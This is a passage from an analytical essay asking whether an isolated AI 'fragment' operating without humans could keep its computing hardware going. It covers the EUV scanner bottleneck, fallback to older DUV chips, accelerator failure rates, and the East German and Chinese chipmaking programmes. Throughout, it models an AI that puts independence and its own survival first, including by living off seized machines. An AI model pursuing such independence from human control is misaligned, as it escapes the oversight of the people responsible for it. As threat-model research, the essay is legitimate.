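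Better data might not change his growth rates much. Even if chip factories needed several times as much equipment, they would be a modest part of such a large economy, and the tenfold case for robots and computing already gives a rough idea of the effect. His answer is reasonable for an economy that has every technique and only has to build more of everything, but it does not apply to a fragment that lacks one, such as chipmaking. For that fragment, chips are like the control chip in the two-good example, and their small share of capital does not make the lack of them less of a problem.

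The reader was not persuaded even about growth, and replied that it depends on whether enormous spending can speed up a very complex industry with long delivery times. Chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling, if not at the first. Another commenter wondered whether both sides were treating different products as one. It may be hard to quickly expand the supply of machines that print the finest patterns, but quite feasible to make many more chips with larger features. An AI that could run on those coarser chips would need more of them, and more electricity, for the same work, but it would need fewer critical imports.

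## Advanced chips and the supply chain behind them

AI accelerators, the processors that run large AI models, are the import most likely to be critical for an AI trying to operate without humans. Whether a fragment could learn to make them depends more on the machines used to manufacture the chips than on the chips themselves, which are small and contain little material.

### From quartz to server

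An accelerator starts as quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces remove the oxygen, and chemical plants convert the raw silicon to a gas, purify it and deposit it as polysilicon, which has fewer than one foreign atom in a billion. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon in a crucible, touch a seed crystal to the surface and slowly pull out one large crystal, which they saw into discs 300 millimetres across.

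A chip factory, or fab, then builds circuits on these wafers one layer at a time. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography (chip-printing) machines, describes the cycle in the *Strategic report* section of its 2025 annual report. The fab deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist from a plate called a mask. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the unwanted film. A beam of ions may then adjust the silicon's electrical properties before the fab strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. The German optics maker ZEISS says this cycle happens up to a hundred times, and a wafer can take six months to become finished chips.

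An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of thin memory chips. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring, and a server maker adds the power supplies, cooling and network equipment.

| Stage | Leading producers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon for chips | Wacker, Hemlock, Tokuyama | Germany, United States, Japan |
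| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic | Japan, Taiwan, Germany |
| Mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | Japan |
| Machines that write masks | NuFlare, IMS Nanofabrication | Japan, Austria |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japan |
| Special gases | Linde, Air Liquide and others | Plants in many countries |
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan |
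| Etching and deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
| AI servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan |

No country has a leading producer at every stage, though a bloc of six (the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany) would come close. Chinese firms also work at most stages, generally on less advanced products. The table leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers, such as Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that supplies the insulating film in most high-end chip packages. New capacity is still going mainly to the places that already have it. Taiwan and South Korea accounted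 for 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

Some famous bottlenecks are weaker than they look. The crucible that holds molten silicon must not contaminate it, so it is made from exceptionally pure quartz. The best comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where the rock formed with almost no water and cooled over about 100 million years (American Ceramic Society, *Strategic silica sourcing*). *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), a newsletter from the investor Konvoy, estimates that two mines there produce 70–90% of the world's high-purity quartz. Commodity analysts at CRU write in *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* that only the two companies at Spruce Pine, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, can make the top grades economically and on a large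 scale.

The word "economically" matters because Spruce Pine quartz has substitutes. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, lists six other countries that produce high-purity quartz. One of them, China, announced over 35 million tons of reserves in 2025, and initial tests reached a purity of 99.995–99.998%, against more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine. Factory-grown crystals can also replace the natural mineral, but users rarely choose them because they cost about $200 a kilogram by Goodin's figures, roughly 17 times as much as the most expensive natural grade. That price might matter little to an AI cut off from North Carolina, since crucibles are a small part of the cost of a chip. Growing the crystals would still require a feedstock, usually a lower grade of quartz that comes mostly from Brazil and Madagascar.

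Hurricane Helene stopped both Spruce Pine producers in late September 2024. Sibelco announced on 10 October that it was producing and shipping again (Project Blue, *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production*). The interruption was too short to show how the industry would cope with a permanent loss.

### The EUV scanner

A much stronger candidate for a true bottleneck is the EUV scanner, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is

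CD = k₁λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the process and is about 0.3 in demanding production. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the next best light source in use.

Light of this wavelength is hard to make. ASML explains that a generator in its machines shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are 1.4 millimetres apart. ZEISS puts the temperature of the plasma at up to about 220,000°C.

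The light is also hard to focus. Air and glass absorb it, so the whole path has to be in a vacuum and the optics have to be mirrors. Each mirror has more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick. ZEISS says that a mirror takes months to make and that, if it were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. Even a good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, which is one reason the light source has to be so powerful.

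Only ASML assembles the scanner. ZEISS supplies the optics, which weigh 3.5 tons and have more than 35,000 parts, and another German firm, TRUMPF, supplies the laser. TRUMPF says the whole machine weighs 180 tons and has more than 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables and 40,000 screws, while ZEISS gives about 200 tons and "hundreds of thousands" of parts. ASML has 5,100 suppliers and buys in about 80% of its bill of materials. If that percentage is by value, ASML's closure is only about 20%, without accounting for what its suppliers buy.

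ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV systems, or about €240 million each. ASML plans to make about 65 of its standard EUV scanners in 2026. Its announced expansions imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and its managers expect demand to exceed that.

A single EUV scanner could expose a year's replacement processors for an isolated AI with a million accelerators in about eleven days. Suppose the AI loses 9% of its accelerators a year, so it has to make 90,000 replacements. If 60 large processors fit on a wafer and half of them work, that takes 3,000 wafers. At 20 EUV layers per wafer, those wafers need 60,000 exposures, and ASML's current standard model can do 220 an hour. The memory might take another 9,000 wafers (assuming 40 memory chips per processor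 and 400 good ones per wafer), but these need fewer EUV layers.

One scanner would therefore be plenty, and the AI could easily afford to leave a €240 million machine idle for most of the year. Replacing it would be difficult. Even a fragment that needed only one new scanner every ten or twenty years would need people or robots who could polish the mirrors, build the laser and make thousands of other specialised parts. ASML has more than 44,000 employees and spends €4.7 billion a year on research, but it spreads this effort over dozens of machines a year. An isolated fragment would have to maintain nearly the same range of skills for a tiny output. In the earlier formulas, the scanner's factory raises the closure size far more than the scanner does.

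The fragment could postpone this problem for a long time if it already had a working fab. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and the company is extending the life of a model from the early 1990s until at least 2035. But this takes continuous work by its engineers, who have had to redesign obsolete electronics, find substitutes for parts suppliers no longer make, and reverse-engineer components because the people who understood them had retired. EUV scanners have a much shorter record, as ASML shipped the first one for high-volume production in 2018. An AI that planned to live off seized or purchased machines would need a large store of parts and much of what service engineers now know.

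### The price of a self-sufficient region

The best-known estimate of the cost of complete self-sufficiency comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (April 2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. It assumes that every major region has its own complete supply chain. Building these chains would have cost $0.9–1.2 trillion upfront and $45–125 billion more each year, and would have raised chip prices by 35–65%.

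According to *The Staggering Cost of Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency* (2022), by the Japanese bank MUFG, the estimate covers demand in 2019, and its ranges depend on how many local companies each region would need at each stage. Its manufacturing figures include packaging and testing as well as work on wafers. The extra annual cost looks very large compared with the industry's profits, which Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem* puts at $126 billion in 2019. SEMI (2025), a trade body for the companies that supply fabs, calls complete national self-sufficiency "economically impractical".

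These judgements are about what makes commercial sense, which would matter little to an AI that put independence first. The investment isn't prohibitive either. BCG and SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projects $2.3 trillion of investment in fabs by 2032, about twice what the hypothetical self-sufficient regions would cost, though nobody expects that money to make any region self-sufficient.

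The estimate also fits a single fragment poorly. It adds up the costs for all regions and includes chips for cars, phones and washing machines, so it overstates what one AI would need. But it predates the AI boom, and it covers only the cost of building the industry, not the time required. Developing the skills takes the longest. ZEISS dates the research behind EUV lithography to more than 25 years ago, and more money could have shortened that period only to a limited extent.

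McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* finds that equipment and materials cost roughly the same everywhere, and that regional costs differ mainly because of labour productivity, construction, energy and the speed of building. Robots could improve all of these, which suggests that automation would make regional production cheaper. But equipment costs about the same everywhere because fabs all buy it from the same few firms, and a self-sufficient fragment could not buy from them.

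### Accepting older chips

An AI could avoid the hardest machine by using chips made without it. The resolution formula, with k₁ set at 0.3 throughout, roughly estimates the smallest features that other kinds of light can print.

| Light source | Wavelength (nm) | Typical NA | Smallest feature (nm) | Makers of scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, newest optics | 13.5 | 0.55 | 7 | ASML |
| EUV, standard optics | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 | ASML |
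| Argon fluoride laser, with water under the lens | 193 | 1.35 | 43 | ASML, Nikon |
| Krypton fluoride laser | 248 | 0.80 | 93 | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Mercury lamp (i-line) | 365 | 0.65 | 168 | ASML, Nikon, Canon |

The two laser sources produce deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which passes through glass and air. DUV scanners can therefore use lenses and don't need the tin droplets, vacuum path or layered mirrors. An AI that gave up EUV could also do without EUV photoresists, reflective masks and the special machines that inspect those masks. DUV and i-line systems print most of the layers even in the newest chips. ASML sold 279 of these systems in 2025, nearly six times as many as EUV systems.

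The best DUV machines can get below the 43-nanometre limit if the fab splits one fine pattern across several exposures, each with its own deposition and etching steps. This uses more masks and creates more chances for defects. A fragment that gave up EUV would therefore need more etching and deposition machines, which come from a similarly short list of American and Japanese firms.

Making chips without EUV light reduces performance less than one might expect. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 accelerator, released in 2020, without EUV. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second and draws 400 watts. The H100 of 2022, which TSMC made with EUV, performs about 990 trillion and draws 700 watts. An A100 is therefore about a third as fast and uses 1.8 times as much energy per calculation. Replacing a million H100s would take 3.2 million A100s and raise power demand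 from 0.7 gigawatts to about 1.3. Nvidia's newer chips are at least twice as fast as the H100, but part of each generation's improvement comes from better design, which a fragment could also apply to chips made with older methods.

Older chips can run large models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 A100s. An AI that valued independence above speed would clearly benefit from giving up EUV, because it would no longer need the only machine on the list that has a single maker in the world. The older chips would use more electricity, but a few extra power stations could supply it.

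Going back to still older technology would sacrifice far more computing power and energy efficiency. Mid-1990s processors, which fabs printed with i-line light, had about 28,000 transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 98 million for an H100, and ran at about a ninth of the speed. Each square millimetre of silicon therefore had about 1/30,000 of the computing power. Energy per operation depends on capacitance and the square of the voltage. If capacitance was ten times higher and the voltage was 3.3 volts instead of about 0.75, each operation would take about 200 times as much energy. The equivalent of a million H100s would then need some 140 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average American electricity use.

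I-line machines therefore can't make the chips needed to run today's large models, but they could still make chips for the rest of the economy. ASML estimates that about two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones are made with the kind of mature equipment it sold in the 1990s. Such machines could also make motor controllers, sensors and power electronics for robots, so a fragment might need only one advanced fab alongside several simple ones.

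### Electron beams and miniature fabs

An isolated fragment might also be able to use methods that are too slow for commercial production. An electron beam can draw a pattern directly on the resist, without a mask or a scanner. The method is extremely precise, and mask makers already use it to write their masks. The time it takes to expose one layer is

t = (dose × area) / beam current.

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. At a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 10 nanoamperes, exposing half the surface for one layer takes about 41 days. An EUV scanner takes about 16 seconds.

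Using more beams makes writing much faster. The latest mask-writing machines use about a quarter of a million beams and can write a mask in roughly ten hours. A wafer has about five times the area of the pattern on a mask, so at the same rate one layer would take a little over two days. The 60,000 fine layers in the earlier example would take about 350 such machines a full year. An AI with no scanner might accept this speed if it could build the machines. It would also have to accept coarser features, because mask patterns are four times larger than the circuits they print, and writing finer features would take longer.

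Engineers have tried to make the method fast enough for ordinary production. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography worked for years on a machine with thousands of beams but went bankrupt in 2018. Adding beams also does not increase speed proportionally. ASML's new 25-beam inspection machine, which looks for defects rather than writing patterns, is ten times as fast as a single-beam machine.

Another approach is to shrink the whole fab. Japan's Minimal Fab project, started by the national research institute AIST, uses machines about 30 centimetres wide that process wafers half an inch across. Each wafer travels in a sealed container, so the building does not need a clean room. Each machine is meant to process about one wafer a minute. An EUV scanner handles roughly two thousand times as much silicon area as a machine working at that rate.

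The small wafer is a more basic limitation. Its area is about 1.2 square centimetres, while an H100 processor takes up 8.1. The project's machines also print features around a micrometre wide, which was normal in the 1980s. A minimal fab could be very useful for making sensors or replacing obsolete control chips, including those that keep larger fabs running, but its chips could not run a large model. The project shows how small a chip factory can be when speed and fine features do not matter, but it does little to lower the closure size for advanced chips.

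### How long a stock lasts

If a fraction f of a fragment's accelerators fails each year and nothing replaces them, a stock of N₀ chips shrinks to

N(t) = N₀(1 − f)ᵗ

after t years. One million chips failing at 9% a year leave about 620,000 after five years and 390,000 after ten. The 9% is an illustration, and the published data on failures leave a lot of room around it.

Those data come from companies that train AI models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs per server, that is about one interruption a year for every ten GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' memory and computing circuits caused about 30% of the interruptions, or about three a year for every 100 GPUs.

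Other clusters failed more often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or 17 a year for every 100 GPUs, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which is almost the same rate. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for a cluster that size, or 29 failures a year for every 100 GPUs.

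| Share of chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 17% | 39% | 16% | 4 years |

The highest rate is almost certainly too pessimistic for this purpose, because an interruption rarely means that a chip has permanently failed. A single fault, such as a software bug or a loose cable, can stop a whole training job, and technicians often fix it by restarting the server. Some servers also fail repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers. An AI answering questions or planning a factory could also spread its work over many small groups of chips, so that one failure would not stop the rest.

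Repairs could make a stock of chips last even longer. A robot can replace a broken fan or move a working processor from a damaged board to a good one. It cannot easily replace the memory inside an accelerator's package, and memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's data. IBM's clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that many of the faults needed repair by the vendor, which an isolated fragment would not have.

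Failure rates also change as equipment ages. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after its operators dealt with recurring faults. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions on newly introduced accelerators. Chips that survive this early period may fail rarely for years, but they eventually wear out, and clusters only a few years old are too new to show how fast. Running chips cooler and at lower power should delay wear. Older designs may also be more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that the H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100.

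The other equipment in a data centre has to last as well. Solid-state drives, network parts and cooling systems caused about a tenth of the interruptions in Meta's data, and accelerators cannot run without electricity or cooling. A fragment would need spares for all of this equipment, but most of it is much easier to make than an accelerator.

How much an AI needs matters as much as how fast its chips fail. If it can manage with a fraction r of its original stock, it has

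T = ln r / ln(1 − f)

years. An AI that needed only 100,000 of its million chips would have about 24 years at a 9% failure rate and 12 years at 17%. More efficient software would lower r and lengthen both.

Even a very small fab would change the outcome. If a fraction f of chips fails each year, a fragment that makes m chips a year can keep m/f of them running indefinitely. At a 9% failure rate, 10,000 new chips a year would sustain about 111,000. An AI with a large stock of chips and modest needs could have a decade or two to build a slow, wasteful fab for older types of chip. That would be far easier than copying an EUV scanner, but the AI would still have to master wafers, masks, resists, lenses and etching machines without help from the firms that make them now.

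## States that tried to make their own chips: East Germany and China

Two states have tried to build a chip industry while richer countries refused to sell them the best machines. East Germany did so in the 1980s, with about 16 million people. China, which has nearly a third of the world's manufacturing, is doing so now. These are the closest cases in the industry's history to a fragment recreating the supply chain alone, but neither is a full test because both states kept some access to foreign suppliers.

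### East Germany's programme

In June 1977 the East German leadership declared microelectronics a key technology, and it spent billions of marks on the field up to 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of secret police files. A 1977 report to the Central Committee had estimated that the country was up to nine years behind the world leaders, according to Marotz (2021) in *On the way to world class*.

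East Germany wanted chips mainly to help it sell other products. Machine tools were among its most valuable exports to the West, and they increasingly needed computer controls. *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, Gareth Dale's review of three histories of the period, describes a plan to dominate the computer trade inside Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, and use the profits to develop products for Western markets. The plan partly worked within the bloc, where profits on sales were often as high as 50%.

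East Germany's leadership knew that it could not develop the industry alone, but it had few partners. The Western embargo, known as CoCom, blocked many chips and the machines to make them. The Soviet Union kept its military electronics secret even from its allies, and East Germany objected to buying chips from Czechoslovakia. An earlier joint project in data processing, which involved some 70 firms and 300,000 employees in seven countries, had significantly narrowed the gap with the West. This suggests that a larger fragment has an advantage if its parts cooperate.

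The encyclopedia article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt* reports that the programme received about 7% of East Germany's industrial investment between 1986 and 1990. Semiconductor output rose almost ninefold in eight years. Yet more than a decade of effort had done little more than keep pace with Western progress. By Dale's figures, the industry remained four or five years behind West Germany and seven or eight behind the United States.

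Its most famous product was the U61000, a one-megabit memory chip that could store about 35 typewritten pages. The state commissioned it in 1986 from a research centre in Dresden and the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, and the makers presented it to East German leader Erich Honecker on 12 September 1988. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's catalogue entry, *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, adds that some employees swapped the original for a similar part just before the ceremony. The programme had produced samples but was still far from mass production. By July 1989 IBM was mass-producing chips with four times the capacity, including at a plant near Stuttgart in West Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Increases Production of Vital 4-Megabit Memory Chips* (1989).

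Even this much required a lot of foreign equipment. The Stasi obtained embargoed hardware, software and know-how in the West, and Japan's Toshiba was among the firms that made illicit deals. East Germany imported two entire chip factories. But it paid inflated prices and bribes, and the sellers could not offer long-term service for machines they had sold illicitly. Engineers could not freely share what they learned from smuggled equipment. Buthmann, who studied the archives of Carl Zeiss Jena, remarks that the company's military work mainly passed on excessive secrecy to civilian production.

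Having a foreign chip to copy was of limited help because the chip's physical form does not reveal the tightly controlled process that produced it. Copying also became harder and more expensive as the features shrank.

East Germany also tried to make its own chipmaking tools. In 1986–87 the ruling party, the SED, aimed to build equipment for one-megabit chips and then for four-megabit chips. In 1989 the SED's Politburo reported that a Dresden firm would soon deliver to Zeiss the first East German clean room of the strictest class. The state collapsed before it could find out whether the effort would work.

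### What making everything cost

By different estimates, East Germany made between 50% and 83% of the microelectronic components it used. West Germany made only 20–30% of its own and was several years ahead. These figures cover chips but not the machines and materials used to make them, so the East German industry as a whole was less self-sufficient.

Because East Germany made such a wide range of products, it made very little of each. It produced about half a million of its 256-kilobit memory chips, when production normally became economical at 120 million. Dale gives the production cost as 538 marks per chip and the world price as about 4 Deutschmarks, whereas Eurozine's *Sudden entrepreneurs* gives 534 marks and 17 marks. The two world prices are probably the same price in different currencies, since East German planners valued a Deutschmark at about 4.4 of their own marks in the late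 1980s, which would turn 4 Deutschmarks into 17 or 18 marks. At that rate, the chip cost about thirty times the world price.

An older, simpler chip cost 40 marks when the world price was 1 to 1.50 Deutschmarks. At the same conversion rate, that is six to nine times the world price, so isolation raised costs considerably less for older technology.

Small production runs explain a good deal of the penalty. As a rule of thumb, a chip's unit cost falls by 20–30% each time total output doubles. If b is the fraction saved per doubling, raising output from n₁ to n₂ multiplies the unit cost by

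(1 − b)^log₂(n₂/n₁).

Going from half a million chips to 120 million takes nearly eight doublings, which would cut the cost by a factor of about 6 to 17. Older equipment and a higher proportion of faulty chips probably account for much of the rest of the cost gap. An isolated AI would also miss out on the savings from high-volume production, however clever its engineers were, because it would need few chips of each kind.

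Gerhard Schürer, head of East Germany's State Planning Commission, called the attempt to produce 40–60% of the types of chips made worldwide "commercial madness". The leadership responded to his criticism in May 1988 by describing microelectronics as a strategic task of the first rank (the response is on the website Chronik der Mauer). According to an internal economic report reprinted in the journal Zwie-Gespräch (1995), the subsidy for using and exporting the chips was over 3 billion marks a year.

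That was about 1% of a national income of roughly 270 billion marks. Schürer was right that this made no sense as a business, especially on top of the investment in the factories. But an AI that needed the chips to survive would readily spend 1% of its output on them. For such an AI, the price of East Germany's chips would be less of a problem than the country's continued dependence on foreign tools despite the spending.

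### The controls on China

No EUV scanner has gone to China. The United States pushed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, and the restrictions have since spread to less advanced equipment. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) reports that Chinese firms imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024, and that the Dutch government now blocks many of the better immersion models, which put water under the lens, and limits which factories may import others. Some buyers can still get one older immersion model that can make fairly advanced chips. Other controls cover advanced machines for etching, deposition and measurement.

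The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go much further. According to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026. It would forbid ASML to deal with five leading Chinese chip companies, and its provisions on immersion scanners cover servicing and technical help as well as sales. If it became law, those companies would have to maintain their existing scanners without ASML, which would be a much harder test of self-sufficiency than China has faced so far.

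### What Chinese factories can make

China's most advanced process in large-scale use is "7-nanometre", a label for a generation of chips rather than the size of any feature on them. TSMC began making such chips in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres. China's leading contract manufacturer, SMIC, produces 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures on DUV machines, which makes alignment harder and results in fewer working chips (TrendForce, 2026).

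Reliable numbers are scarce. According to press reports in early 2025, about 40% of the main AI processors produced for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, worked. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Both figures are well over a year old, and Kessler had an obvious interest in showing that the controls were working.

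Huawei's account puts more weight on design. In October 2026 one of its executives, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but said its industry still used DUV, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei hopes to make up part of the difference by shortening the connections inside its chips and packing their circuits more closely, which it says will give it the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Huawei has an interest in promoting this target, but better design would help an AI with old factories in the same way.

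China has made more progress with equipment other than lithography machines. YMTC, which makes memory chips for storage, bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022. It is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines now outsell KLA, a large American equipment supplier. Four years was evidently long enough to replace many foreign machines in one type of factory, at least when the buyer had no choice.

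AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary computer memory, is trying to make it. The lack of EUV machines is less of an obstacle for memory than for processors. The American firm Micron made a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory with DUV machines alone, and ASML's chief executive has said that memory makers adopt EUV partly because one EUV exposure is cheaper than several DUV exposures. Stacking the memory chips may be harder. If a stack has eight chips and each joins successfully 95% of the time, only 66% of the stacks will work.

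China is much weaker in materials. AI Futures Project puts the domestic share of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, below 1% for the two laser-based kinds of DUV machine, and says that Chinese research on EUV resists has barely begun. A factory that used only Chinese tools could therefore still have to stop production if it lost access to a Japanese chemical. TrendForce reports that Chinese industry leaders named design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment as areas in which the United States was holding China back.

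### Building the scanners

China has gone furthest with the oldest kinds of scanner. In November 2026, SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, exhibited a model of its newest dry machines, which have no water under the lens. They use i-line or krypton fluoride light, the two coarsest kinds still common in the industry. The state newspaper Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* relays the company's claims that the machines are in regular factory use, have helped make over 10 million wafers and have core systems under full domestic control. HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* puts the domestic share of key parts at over 90%.

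A few machines could account for the ten million wafers. A scanner that handled 150 wafers an hour and ran 92% of the time would make about 1.2 million passes a year. If SMEE counts each pass as a wafer, four machines could reach the total in a little over two years. The Chinese commentator Song Zhongping told the press that it was too early to speak of fully domestic chipmaking, because the real difficulty was getting a whole production line to work together with acceptable yields and costs.

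Chinese buyers also still prefer ASML machines when they can get them. A new factory in Liaoning, which will make sensor chips on small, old-fashioned wafers, has just installed two, according to *Китай готовит новую фабрику микросхем* (2026). The factory's owners want the best yields they can buy, so their choice does not show that Chinese scanners cannot do the work. But it does mean that domestic machines are used less in real production, and they need that use to improve.

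Immersion machines are at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the state-owned company Aishengna was making them (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, whereas ASML makes about 130 a year. Aishengna absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose prototype SMIC had been testing since September 2025. Some critical parts still come from Japan. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that producing a handful of machines does not show that they can work accurately and reliably over thousands of wafers.

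In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen held a prototype EUV machine, in an investigation carried by Daily Sabah as *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). Former ASML engineers helped build it, and according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) they worked under false names. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, adds that the team used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at online auctions, and that the machine's optics remained well behind those of ZEISS.

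Ten months later a start-up showed a separate EUV light source, switched off, at a trade fair in Shanghai. English reports call the company Langdao Silex, and Russian reports call it Landau Flint. It claims that the source produces more than 15 watts and has run continuously for over 100 hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, and measures the power after collecting the light, when less of it remains. The company also says that 90% of the parts are domestic, but not whether this is by number or by value. Either way, the other 10% could include the parts that are hardest to make.

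*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, gives two reasons to discount such announcements. Chinese state funding produces many overlapping projects, some of which survive for political reasons after failing technically, and officials use announcements to impress audiences at home and abroad. The paper's example is an electron-beam machine that received heavy publicity but will probably have little commercial value.

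Forecasts of when China will catch up vary widely, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecast or target | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, as Reuters reported | – | First working chips in 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | – | First working chips nearer 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Machines not yet ready for commercial use by 2030 |
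| The bank UBS | Volume production in 2028–31 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7-nanometre production around 2035 | Large-scale production in 2037–44 |

AI Futures Project bases its dates on how long the same steps took elsewhere. It judges the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 to be roughly as advanced as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial production of 5-nanometre chips with ASML's EUV machines in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those demonstrations. The same interval gives 2037 to 2039 for China. Another estimate takes 2015 or 2021 as the start of serious Chinese efforts and adds the 23 years between the first industrial EUV consortium and commercial production.

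The method is based on only one company, ASML. China knows which of ASML's approaches worked, can hire people who have done it before and has huge sums of state money, but ASML had the world's best chipmakers as partners and suppliers that were already excellent. The group's dates seem a reasonable first estimate for commercial production, and the news from Aishengna a month later does not contradict them. A few immersion machines may be in Chinese factories years before they are used to produce 7-nanometre chips on a large scale.

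### Enough to survive on

The forecasters focus on large-scale commercial production because China wants to compete with the United States, and AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers might want more than a hundred EUV machines a year. An AI that only had to replace its own broken chips could manage with far fewer. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, thirteen years before its customers used EUV for commercial production. An isolated AI might be able to rely on machines at that stage of development.

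In the earlier example, an AI replaces a million accelerators with 3.2 million older ones that need no EUV. If 9% fail each year, it has to make 288,000 replacements a year. If each wafer holds 60 processors, as before, but only a third of them work, and each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the processors take 576,000 exposures a year. Memory might take about another 430,000, on the earlier assumptions and with 15 exposures per wafer. A mediocre scanner that handled 100 wafers an hour, about a third of the speed of ASML's, and worked 60% of the time could make about 525,000 exposures a year.

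Two such scanners would therefore be enough. The AI would need four for its stock of chips to also grow by 7% a year, doubling in about ten years. Aishengna plans to build five in 2026.

Even the Shanghai light source looks less hopeless by this standard. ASML's early production scanners exposed about 125 wafers an hour with 250 watts, so 15 watts of usable light might expose seven or eight. At that rate, one machine would take about eleven months to make the 60,000 EUV exposures needed for the original example's million modern accelerators. The output would be lower still if the power were measured where ASML measures it. But the company claims to have run its source for only a hundred hours so far, and the job would take about eight thousand. The source would also need mirrors, stages and masks to work as a scanner.

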